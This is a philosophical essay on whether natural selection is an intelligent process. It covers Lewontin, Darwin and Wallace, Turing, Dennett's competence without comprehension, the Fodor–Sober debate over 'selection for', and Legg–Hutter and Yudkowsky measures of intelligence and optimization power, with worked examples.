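# Whether natural selection counts as an intelligent process

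## What natural selection does and what "intelligent" might mean

Through natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin set out the process at length in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) as the main explanation for how well living things fit their surroundings. It produces eyes, wings and camouflage that look engineered, without any planning or understanding. Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists still call it intelligent, or closely related to intelligence, because it finds good solutions to hard problems. Others object that it finds them very slowly, or that it isn't aimed at solving problems at all. Much of this dispute is about what "intelligent" means, but once a definition is fixed, evidence can settle questions about how fast selection finds solutions, what resources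 it uses and how wide a range of problems it can solve.

### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Fitness, a type's expected reproductive success in a given environment, is heritable, so parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, but offered two formulations of his own.

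Lewontin's smallest example is a flask in which two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. Suppose that one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and that the flask starts with a thousand cells of each. After three hours, the fast strain has doubled nine times and the slow strain six, so fast cells outnumber slow ones by eight to one. After six hours, the ratio is 64 to one. Lewontin chose this case because no cell goes hungry or fights another, which shows that natural selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. The proportions of the two strains change, but no individual cell improves. If both strains divided at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same. If each daughter cell's division time were random rather than inherited, fast cells would still leave more daughters, but those daughters would be no faster than average, so the population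 would not come to divide faster.

The same thing happens with bare molecules. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chain molecule that can carry genetic information, into a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant strands. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

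Evolution is heritable change from any cause, and people easily credit selection with the effects of the other causes. Mutation supplies new variants, and selection changes how common they are. Drift is change by luck. If someone spills most of a flask of cells and the few left happen to be slow dividers, the slow strain becomes more common, but not because it is slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats this causal point as central, because different rates of reproduction alone don't show whether the variation caused the difference or whether repeated runs from the same start would come out alike. In a passage reproduced on Darwin Online, an archive of his works, Darwin complained that critics accused him of explaining everything by selection, when he had called it "the main but not the exclusive means of modification".

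The distinction matters to whether selection is intelligent because a filter alone is much less impressive than a filter combined with whatever supplies the candidates. Someone who cites the eye as proof of what selection can do is citing a product of both.

### Which question, and about what

Whether natural selection is intelligent is a separate question from whether an intelligence guided evolution and from how intelligent animals evolved. An intelligence that guided evolution would be a being outside the process, using selection as a tool. Intelligent animals are some of the products of the process. A process can produce brains without resembling one, so the intelligence of crows and people is not direct evidence for or against the intelligence of selection.

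The remaining question is whether the process itself is intelligent, and people use "the process" to mean at least three things. They may mean the mechanism, which is Lewontin's three conditions at work. They may mean a population or species, which has members, a history, and a gene pool that changes with that history. Or they may mean all life together, which has produced everything from photosynthesis to immune systems. The mechanism is the hardest to picture as having a goal or a memory, because it is a regularity and not an object. All life together has the longest list of achievements, but the lineages responsible mostly evolved separately, and a solution that arose in one was seldom available to the others.

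If the population is what counts as intelligent, one has to say which population, because selection can act at several levels. Lewontin argued that the three conditions can apply to molecules, cells, organisms, groups and even ecosystems, though he thought direct evidence for selection above and below the level of the organism was very thin. One of his better-documented cases concerns gene variants in house mice. Males with one copy of such a variant pass it on in more than half of their successful sperm, so it spreads. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, which holds it back. Where the variant causes sterility, a small group in which it takes over may also die out. Selection among sperm therefore favours the variant, while selection among mice and among groups opposes it, and "the population" could mean the genes, the mice or the groups of mice.

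### From a chooser to a search

Darwin's own language did much to start the argument. In 1859 he wrote that natural selection was "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation in the world. The comparison of editions on Darwin Online shows that he added the word "metaphorically" a year later. By 1861 he was answering critics. Some had objected that selection implies conscious choice in the animals that change, and so could not apply to plants, which have no will. Others had objected that he had made selection into "an active power or Deity". In his reply, also on Darwin Online, he granted that the term was literally a misnomer. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of "elective affinities" without supposing that an acid chooses anything, and that nobody objected when an author described gravity as ruling the planets. He used "Nature" to mean only the combined action and product of many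 natural laws.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, thought that disclaimers of this kind were not working. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, he reported two fresh misreadings. An article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had charged Darwin with blindness for not seeing that natural selection requires the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser", like the breeder in Darwin's frequent comparisons. The French philosopher Paul Janet, as Wallace understood him from a review, held that thought and direction were essential to natural selection. Wallace blamed the term and the habit of personifying Nature, which he admitted sharing. He proposed that Darwin adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which he thought nobody could take to imply a chooser. He also thought the metaphor wrong in substance, because Nature mostly exterminates the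 worst variants rather than picking out special ones.

Wallace also complained in the letter that Darwin used "natural selection" sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change that this preservation produces, a distinction that is still useful. Today the term more often has the second sense, the change in a population that follows when heritable differences cause differences in survival or reproduction. In his reply of 5 July, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin called the criticism unanswerable. He kept the term, partly because Spencer's "survival of the fittest" cannot serve as a noun governing a verb, and partly because he valued the link with artificial selection. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Wallace went through his own copy of the *Origin*, striking out "natural selection" and pencilling Spencer's phrase in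 the margin.

The two men also disagreed about how much selection has to do. Wallace held that every part of every species is always varying, so favourable variations are ready whenever conditions change and selection only has to remove the others. Darwin thought this went too far, because if everything varied, he did not think different species would reach the same end by such diverse means. In his view, selection works with whichever variations happen to arise.

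Wallace was right that selection needs no chooser, but a process might be intelligent without one, a possibility neither man raised. The mathematician Alan Turing came close to it in a 1948 paper, published only after his death, that grouped together intellectual, genetical and cultural searches. In a passage Langdon quotes in *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*, Turing describes evolution as a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion, and says that intellectual activity also consists mainly of various kinds of search. This is probably the most direct way to relate selection to thought. It does not make them the same, because a search can be done well or badly, and with or without any understanding of what is being sought.

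Two years later Turing proposed building a simple "child machine", educating it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure standing for the hereditary material, changes to the machine for mutations, and the experimenter's judgment for natural selection. But unlike selection, the experimenter in his comparison is intelligent, and Turing hoped this would make the process faster. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who has traced the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might cure it, while evolution has to wait for a random one. Turing added that evolution cannot search systematically, because it cannot keep track of the genetic combinations already tried.

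### Four kinds of definition

Whether Turing's contrast is one of kind or only of degree depends on how intelligence is defined. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) drew on a collection of about 70 definitions. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) casts doubt on whether any one of them could serve psychology, philosophy and engineering alike. Four kinds of definition matter for natural selection.

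The strictest definitions of intelligence stay close to the human case and require understanding. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that intelligence involves the ability to reason, plan, think abstractly and comprehend complex ideas. They also quote the psychologist James Drever, who found the lowest level of intelligence where an animal is aware, "however dimly", of the relevance of its behaviour to an objective. Such definitions apply only to a subject that could be aware or comprehend. A flask of evolving bacteria contains no such subject, so by these definitions natural selection is clearly not intelligent.

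The main dispute is whether the definition is too narrow. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as an effect of reasoning and planning that other capacities might also produce. For them, a system's internal workings do not matter if it performs well. If they are right, natural selection's lack of understanding does not settle whether it is intelligent.

**Achieving goals.** Their own definition is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) singles out the variety of tasks and environments as what sets this approach apart from simply maximizing reward. The formal version is

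$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule for the observations and numerical rewards the agent receives. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of 20 bits about one millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over all environments in $E$.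 *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes it informally as performance in all computable environments, with the simpler ones counting more.

The weighting strongly affects how systems rank. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, performs superbly in one fairly complex environment but achieves hardly anything elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that only tallies which actions have been rewarded after which observations scores higher.

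Applying this formula to natural selection requires specifying the agent, its actions and its rewards. The obvious choice is to treat the population as the agent, its new variants as the actions, and births and deaths as the response. The reward would then presumably be the number of descendants. Legg and Hutter warned against such a measure in a remark about testing animals, observing that if success meant survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Someone who argues that selection is intelligent could choose another goal, but would need a reason to attribute it to the population rather than the observer.

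The time selection takes is a second difficulty. Legg and Hutter say that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. Their formula only partly reflects this. In one of their example environments, the agent earns a reward by alternating between two actions, and the reward halves with every cycle, so an agent that takes ten cycles to learn this can collect only about a thousandth of the total reward. A population that needs thousands of generations would get almost nothing there, but it might do well in an environment where rewards come late. Nobody can calculate its total score across all environments, because no program can compute $K$ in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure is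 useful here for showing what a claim about selection would have to specify.

**Efficiency.** Some definitions of intelligence require efficient use of resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" combines a similar requirement with breadth. Legg and Hutter reject this requirement. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not rate it above the person because its brain was smaller. That seems right about rats, but the argument is less persuasive when the resource is the number of attempts, and their own measure does reward an agent for learning quickly from little data. How efficient natural selection appears depends heavily on whether we count years, generations,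 organisms born or energy consumed. A bacterial population that adapts within a short time may still go through a huge number of organisms.

**Learning.** The psychologist Walter Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Definitions like this don't require comprehension, and under them species look like plausible learners to some biologists. To apply Dearborn's definition, one must specify what the learner is and distinguish what it has retained from what merely happened to it. The fast bacteria in Lewontin's flask learned nothing, since they divided at the rate they had inherited. But the population came to contain more of the type that does well in broth, and this would remain true if it were moved to a fresh flask. Dearborn's wording leaves open whether the population profited by experience or was only altered by it. François Chollet more recently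 defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which means that the resources used must again be counted.

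## Dennett's view: design without a designer

R. B. MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, complained in 1868 that the whole theory amounted to the absurd claim that making a perfect and beautiful machine does not require knowing how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that MacKenzie had summed up Darwin correctly and that the claim was true. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from MacKenzie's attack. In the passage that Dennett quotes, MacKenzie accuses Darwin of thinking "Absolute Ignorance" fit to take the place of "Absolute Wisdom".

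Dennett paired this with a similar inversion that he found in Turing: a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In *Comment on Schliesser*, Dennett (2018) called the two ideas "a pair of sibling species". He described what they share as "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding it. In Turing's case the machine itself lacks understanding, whereas in Darwin's case the process that builds organisms lacks it. Some of those organisms, such as humans, do understand what they are doing.

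### Selection as an algorithm

Dennett set out the argument at greatest length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He starts by defining an algorithm as a procedure, like long division, whose steps are simple enough to carry out without insight. It works equally well in pencil or on a chip, and the result is guaranteed if every step is carried out correctly. Dennett holds that natural selection is an algorithm in this sense. Lewontin's flask is a good example, because nothing in it counts or compares cells.

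An algorithm need not have a purpose, and Dennett illustrates this with a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people pair off and the losers drop out, then after ten rounds one person will have won ten tosses in a row. The organiser can guarantee this in advance but can't predict who it will be. The winner has no special talent and is as likely as anyone to lose the eleventh toss. A tennis tournament can use the same elimination format, but its winner would probably win again. Evolution resembles the tennis tournament to the extent that heritable traits decide who succeeds, and the coin-tossing tournament to the extent that chance does, as in genetic drift.

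A single round of selection achieves very little. Design accumulates over many rounds, in a process Dennett describes as research and development. The trials take time and energy, and many organisms die in them. Copying preserves whatever worked, so later trials can build on it. On this account, an eye is the result of an enormous number of past trials. Dennett thought human engineering was the same sort of work, so he was willing to say that organisms really are designed.

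Dennett ruled out what he called a "skyhook", a mind that exists from the start with no history of its own. He accepted "cranes", which speed up design work but are themselves products of earlier, slower work. His examples of cranes include sexual reproduction and brains.

Dennett explains how a process without understanding can produce design, but not how many trials the process needs. His account therefore doesn't show that selection is a good algorithm. Trying every combination of a lock is also mechanical and certain to succeed, but it is inefficient.

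### The cuckoo's reason

In a 1987 essay, Dennett used the example of the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick, still naked and blind, uses its back to push the host's eggs out of the nest one at a time. The host parents then bring all their food to the cuckoo chick. The chick has a good reason to remove the eggs, because they would hatch into rivals for food. But it has never met a rival and cannot know what an egg turns into. The host parents don't know the reason either, since they keep feeding the chick, and the cuckoo's own parents are absent.

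A reason can matter even when nobody has it. Suppose cuckoo chicks once inherited slightly different reactions to hard objects pressing against their backs. Some squirmed and pushed, while others lay still. In a nest, those objects are mostly eggs, so the chicks that pushed more often had the nest to themselves. They ate more, were more likely to survive and breed, and had chicks that pushed too. Among these, the ones that pushed backwards and upwards did best. After many generations, nearly every chick heaved out eggs. No bird ever needed to think that eggs become rivals. But if eggs did *not* become rivals, pushing would have brought no advantage, and the habit would not have spread.

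Dennett called such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why the behaviour exists, and a biologist can discover it, but nobody need have thought of it before then. One could test whether the chick understands the reason by changing the situation. A chick with only a reflex should push out a pebble of the right size, while a chick that understood would have no reason to, because a pebble doesn't compete for food. Dennett contrasted the chick with a cold-blooded human murderer who knows what he is doing and why, and thought there were many degrees in between.

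The rationale for a behaviour may be harder to find than the behaviour itself. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Dennett borrowed an explanation from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Before there were buildings, almost the only thing with this symmetry was another animal facing the viewer. The circuits are useful because they warn an animal that it is being looked at, perhaps by a predator, a rival or a mate. An engineer building an alarm for a fish might well use the same simple method and accept some false alarms for the sake of speed.

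### What Gaudí had that termites lack

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett notes that some termite mounds closely resemble the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona. He argues that the church had a boss who planned it in advance, but "there is no Gaudí in the termite castle", as *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) quotes him. No termite has a plan of the mound. Each one responds to what it meets, and the mound results from a vast number of these responses.

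Comprehension gave Gaudí abilities that termites lack. He could picture a tower before it was built, see that it was wrong and discard it. A lineage of termites can lose a bad design only by building it and suffering the consequences. Gaudí could also explain his reasons, so that builders who never met him could continue the work and know which parts they were free to change.

*Decoupling Design* objects that this contrast brings back the far-sighted designer in human form. It also notes that Dennett himself compared the brain to a termite colony. If no neuron has a plan of the church, it is not obvious where Gaudí's plan was. Dennett answered that understanding is made of parts that don't understand. In a passage that Alex Callinicos (1996) quotes, he describes a mind as the product of "semi-minded and mindless bits", with no miracle ingredient added. In the human case, he gave much of the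 credit to language and accumulated culture, which make forethought and planning possible.

If Dennett is right about brains, a whole can understand even though none of its parts do. The mindlessness of births, deaths and copying errors is therefore not enough to show that natural selection isn't intelligent. Anyone who denies that it is intelligent has to say what the process as a whole lacks. Dennett's answer is representation. Gaudí's idea of the church affected the building before the church existed, but Dennett found nothing in selection that represents an outcome before it happens.

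### Why he speaks of Mother Nature

Dennett nevertheless wrote freely about what "Mother Nature" had in mind. The habit comes from his theory of the intentional stance, in which you predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what would be rational given them, and expecting it to do that. Most people play against a chess computer this way, because tracing its circuits would be hopeless. The simpler "design stance" assumes only that a thing will work as designed, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring.

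In a 1983 paper on animal behaviour, Dennett compared the assumption of rationality with the assumption in biology that a feature exists because it solves some problem well. Either assumption can be false, but both can lead to discoveries. In Dennett's idiom, a biologist who asks what the symmetry circuit is good for is asking what Mother Nature had in mind.

Dennett often quoted a rule that Francis Crick credited to the chemist Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." He took it as a warning to biologists that when a feature looks pointless, they may have missed what it does and should look again. Looking again won't always reveal a function, as anatomical flaws show, and the advice doesn't require evolution to have a mind.

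Dennett's 1987 essay begins with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which are struck in American mints from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but if the owner of the Panamanian drinks franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. What the machine detects depends on what someone selected it for. Dennett thought the same was true of organs, with natural selection in place of the franchise owner.

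He then applies this to people. Suppose you want to be alive in 2401, so you build a robot to carry and protect a capsule in which you will sleep until then. You won't be awake to control it, so the robot must make plans, learn from mistakes and bargain with other robots. Many philosophers would say that its purposes are only borrowed from you. Dennett replies that, by this standard, ours are borrowed too. In Richard Dawkins's picture, our bodies are survival machines for genes, and genes cannot want or plan anything. The chain of borrowed purposes therefore ends in a process that represents nothing. Dennett concludes that if any purposes are original, they are those of natural selection. In *Granny versus mother nature*, a 1996 reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, he praises Darwin's theory for explaining how meaning can arise in small steps from things that have none.

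Some philosophers accept much of this but find the talk of Mother Nature unnecessary. Ruth Millikan agreed with Dennett that natural selection is important for understanding the mind, but in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* she reverses the order of his stances. She treats natural design as more basic, and our attributions of beliefs and purposes as guesses about its effects. Dennett held that we interpret even design through the intentional stance, which always leaves room for more than one interpretation.

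Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects more narrowly that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs are superfluous, since she simply does what she "desires". This seems right. To predict that a thirsty man will walk to an empty fridge, we need to know that he believes there is beer in it. Natural selection has no equivalent, because whether a variant succeeds depends on how things are, not on what anyone believes about them.

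### Does Dennett call selection intelligent?

In his 1987 essay, Dennett denies that natural selection has foresight or purpose, though his vocabulary can suggest otherwise. He describes selection as exquisitely sensitive to reasons, which it "recognises" and "appreciates", but he puts most of these verbs in quotation marks. He explains that selection can do this without intelligence because a variant with a good reason behind it leaves more copies, which is all he means by "recognition".

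Dennett adds that the appearance of intelligence is an illusion that comes from seeing only part of the process. Evolution may have tried stupid moves along with the smart ones, but the stupid ones failed and disappeared from view. In a 2005 *New York Times* essay against the intelligent-design movement, he said more bluntly that the designs in nature are brilliant but the process that generates them has no intelligence of its own. He was a little less strict when he discussed the psychologist Jonathan Schull's idea that species are intelligent, which he took up again in a 1990 comment.

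Dennett holds that natural selection produces excellent designs but is not an intelligent process. His argument from unseen failures is less decisive than it seems, because inventors also discard most of their bad ideas unseen. Such failures would show that selection is unintelligent only if there were far more of them than an intelligent designer would need, or if the process had no way of avoiding the worst ones. His stronger argument is that selection does not represent anything, but this matters only to people whose definition of intelligence requires representation. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by performance alone, so the argument does not apply under their definition.

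### Can a mindless process select *for* anything?

Dennett's account requires that hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection could support such claims. Their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) accepts that species evolved from common ancestors but, as Faculty of Language (2017) explains in a sympathetic restatement, objects to the claim that natural selection explains how this happened. In *It Got Eaten*, published in the London Review of Books, Godfrey-Smith compared their critique to Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism, which seriously damaged a research programme through general arguments rather than experiments.

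Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs the argument from the heart example. In a hypothetical population, some animals have hearts and others do not. Those with hearts pump blood and thump, and the others do neither. Some generations later, all the animals have hearts. Both traits have spread, so there was selection *of* both. Biologists add that there was selection *for* pumping only, and that thumping was a free-rider. If so, pumping would have spread without thumping, but thumping would not have spread without pumping.

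Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask what could make these claims about imaginary cases true. They see two possibilities. One is a mind that cares about pumping but not noise, but natural selection has no mind. The other is a set of laws about which traits win, and they think there are none, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. They conclude that natural selection did not select for one trait rather than the other.

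This rests on a point about language, which Fodor's *Against Darwinism* describes as a tension between Darwinism and "intensional" theories, spelled with an *s*. Replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true intensional statement false. King George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he did not wonder whether Scott was Scott. Statements about what people want or believe are often intensional. Statements about what is "selected for" appear to be intensional too, which is odd if nobody is doing the selecting.

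Dennett and Fodor had already debated an earlier version of the argument in an exchange that appears in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007). It centred on spandrels, the tapering spaces where arches meet beneath a dome, which Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin had used as a model for biological features that are by-products. Dennett replied that spandrels are no alternative to adaptation, because there would be no spandrels unless something had favoured the arches. Fodor answered that an architect chose the arches, and that his question was what plays the architect's role where there is no architect. On this point, Fodor had the stronger argument, because saying that by-products depend on adaptations doesn't explain what makes one trait the adaptation and the other the by-product.

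Dennett had given a fuller answer twenty years earlier. Some enzymes correct errors in the assembly of proteins. They don't understand that these are errors, but the ability to remove them spread because they were errors. Dennett agreed with Fodor that such claims are intensional. He thought that anyone who says eyes are for seeing already accepts that selection can distinguish between reasons, and that it can do so without representing anything. He adopted Fodor's first possibility, Mother Nature, but without attributing a mind to it.

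Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, defines selection without referring to Mother Nature. On his definition, there is selection for a trait if and only if having the trait *causes* organisms to reproduce more successfully. He illustrates this with a toy containing balls of three sizes and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The large balls are all red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom, and they do so because they are small, not because they are green.

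Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what a sieve selects depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the small particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober grants that someone has to stipulate whether large or small counts as winning, but the toy sorts by size and not by colour either way. He adds that nobody has to stipulate anything in nature, because winning there means surviving and reproducing.

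The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, reviewing the book in the *Boston Review*, also replied that the difference is causal. According to the summary in Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, they argued that a dark colour is selected because it helps some moths to reproduce, and that no further mechanism has to pick it out. *Two philosophers review What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), published on Why Evolution Is True, quotes their verdict that the book's argument is "biologically irrelevant and philosophically confused".

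Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that people can tell causes from correlates. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, they said, you can try the whisky and the ice separately. But they denied that *natural selection* can do anything similar, and demanded a mechanism connecting the fact that a trait improves reproduction with the fact that there is selection for it. Sober answers that these are the same fact under two descriptions, so no mechanism could connect them. If his definition of "selection for" is acceptable, this settles the matter, and it is hard to see what else biologists could mean by the term.

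In a debate with Sober, Fodor shifted to the claim that there can be no *theory* of selection for traits. The evidence is against this too. Sober points out that gravity also depends on circumstances, since the pull on the earth depends on the mass and position of everything else. He offers R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio as an example of a general rule about selection. Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, they mate at random, and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. If the next generation has 100 members, each with one father and one mother, the average male has 1.25 offspring and the average female has five. Parents who produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren, and selection will favour producing daughters whenever males are in excess, whatever the species.

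An experimenter can separate the effects of two genes that always occur together by disabling each in turn and comparing the results. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were still right that no such experiment takes place in a population. Both traits spread together, even if one is mildly harmful, unless mutation or recombination happens to produce an organism with only one of them. Turing's experimenter, who traces the cause of a weakness and thinks of a cure, therefore has an advantage over natural selection that an appeal to causation does not remove.

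The causal reply also leaves some questions about function open. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. Its ancestors prospered because the small dark things they snapped at were usually food. That history involves both small dark things and food, so it alone doesn't settle which of them the frog's visual system is for detecting, or whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake. Dennett thought that when two such interpretations fit equally well, no further fact determines which is correct.

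Sober's toy is a problem for the view that sensitivity to reasons is a sign of intelligence. The toy sorts balls by size rather than colour, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. Unlike natural selection, however, it cannot build on earlier results. If it is shaken again, the same balls fall through the same holes, whereas the winners in a population leave varied offspring, and the next round of sorting starts with those.

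## The view that selection optimizes with almost no intelligence

Each round of selection starts from the winners of the last, so a population can arrive at results that chance would almost never produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed measuring how unlikely such results are and comparing that with the resources used to reach them. He concluded that evolution is an optimizer that works across many domains but has almost no intelligence. His case for calling it an optimizer is strong, but his claim about its intelligence is harder to defend because it depends on how one counts resources, and neither he nor his critics found a good general way to do that.

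### Measuring results by their improbability

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had linked intelligence with selection half a century earlier. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) treated intelligence as basically the power to select appropriately from a set. He meant selection in general, not just natural selection. A chess player selects a legal move, for example, and someone sitting a test selects an answer. Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify selection the way a steam engine lets the person who works its controls and feeds its fire use a little power to direct a great deal more. If intelligence is the power to select, it comes in degrees, and something without a mind could have some.

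Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, described a way to calculate the amount. List every possible outcome and rank them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, and divide by the total number. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target that the process hit. Optimization power is the fraction expressed in bits, where each bit stands for one halving:

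$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome achieved, and $P$ is the probability under a baseline, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. If all outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, $P$ is the fraction just described. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle. Better cars are possible, but the Corolla still scores very highly because arrangements at least as good are so rare. An eye or a wing would score highly for the same reason.

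A high score means little unless there is some reason to think that the process was heading for that outcome. Any string of thirty coin tosses looks like a one-in-a-billion success to someone who decides afterwards that it was the target. *Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky published that October, therefore adds the condition that describing a process as optimization must improve our predictions, and that no simpler description may do as well. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition, because we can predict its tosses without supposing that it prefers heads. Deep Blue meets it, because an observer can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky took this condition as a test of when to adopt Dennett's intentional stance.

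Natural selection often passes the test for optimization. Fisher's argument about sex ratios lets us predict that a population with too many males will shift towards producing daughters, whichever mutations bring this about. But selection doesn't always favour a consistent direction. Yudkowsky pointed out that gene variant A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. A population cycling through these variants keeps changing, but no ranking of the three makes every change an improvement, so he did not count the cycle as optimization.

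### Twenty sites

A small example separates the score from the work needed to achieve it. Suppose a genome has 20 sites, each either a one or a zero, and fitness is the number of ones. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible genomes. If the baseline makes them all equally likely, the genome with 20 ones scores exactly 20 bits. A genome with 18 ones scores less, because 211 genomes have 18 or more: one with no zeros, 20 with one zero and 190 with two. These are about one in 4,970 of all possible genomes, so a genome with 18 ones scores about 12.3 bits.

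These scores depend on an ordering and a baseline. If the environment changes so that zeros are better, the all-ones genome becomes the worst possible and scores 0 bits. If only ten of the sites affect fitness, it scores 10 bits, because it ties for first place with every genome that has ones at those ten sites. The baseline would change if mutation were biased so that, without selection, each site would be a one 90% of the time. About 12% of genomes would then be all ones by chance, so the all-ones genome would score only 3 bits.

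We can compare three ways of finding the all-ones genome under the original assumptions. The first is a blind sampler, which generates genomes at random until it finds the right one, after about 1,050,000 tries on average. Keeping a list of failures to avoid repeating them would halve that number, but as Turing noted, evolution has no such list.

The second method is a very simple model of natural selection. It starts with one random parent and makes a copy in which each site has a one-in-20 chance of flipping. If the child is no worse than the parent, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the child dies and the parent produces another. Progress is quick while many zeros remain, because many different flips would help, but it slows towards the end. When a single zero is left, finishing requires a child that flips that site and no other, which happens about once in 53 tries. For a genome of $n$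 sites, a standard estimate of the average number of tries is $e \cdot n \cdot \ln n$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For 20 sites this gives about 160, but the true average from a random start is about 130. The estimate is somewhat high for such a short genome because it keeps only the largest term.

A third solver knows in advance that the sites act independently. She measures one genome, then flips each site in turn and keeps the flip if fitness rises. After 21 measurements she is certain to have the best genome.

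All three achieve 20 bits, but the blind sampler needs about 8,000 times as many tries as the parent-and-child method, which needs about six times as many as the solver. The solver's advantage is that she knows something about the problem before she begins, not necessarily that she thinks faster or harder. Someone who also knew that ones are better than zeros could write down the answer on the first try. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about far more than Einstein could, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

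Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose that only the all-ones genome has an advantage and all the others are equally fit. Finding it is still worth 20 bits. But the solver who assumes independence will almost certainly find that no single flip helps, and will finish her 21 tries with the wrong answer. The parent-and-child method also gets no guidance from fitness until it reaches the all-ones genome, so it wanders at random and needs well over a million tries. It does slightly worse than blind sampling because many of its children are exact copies of their parents.

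### Power, difficulty and intelligence

Shane Legg, who defines intelligence by performance alone, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the whole space slopes towards it. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Very simple programs can therefore get enormous scores. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the centre of a space. Enlarging the space can raise the score without limit, but it doesn't make the point any harder to find.

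A contributor to the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with a famously hard problem in logic. In the subtraction task, a program receives two numbers and must find a third that makes a sum correct. In the logic task, it must find which variables in a formula should be true to make the whole formula true. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, a pocket calculator earns the same score as a program that could solve the logic problem quickly, although no one knows how to write such a program for the general case.

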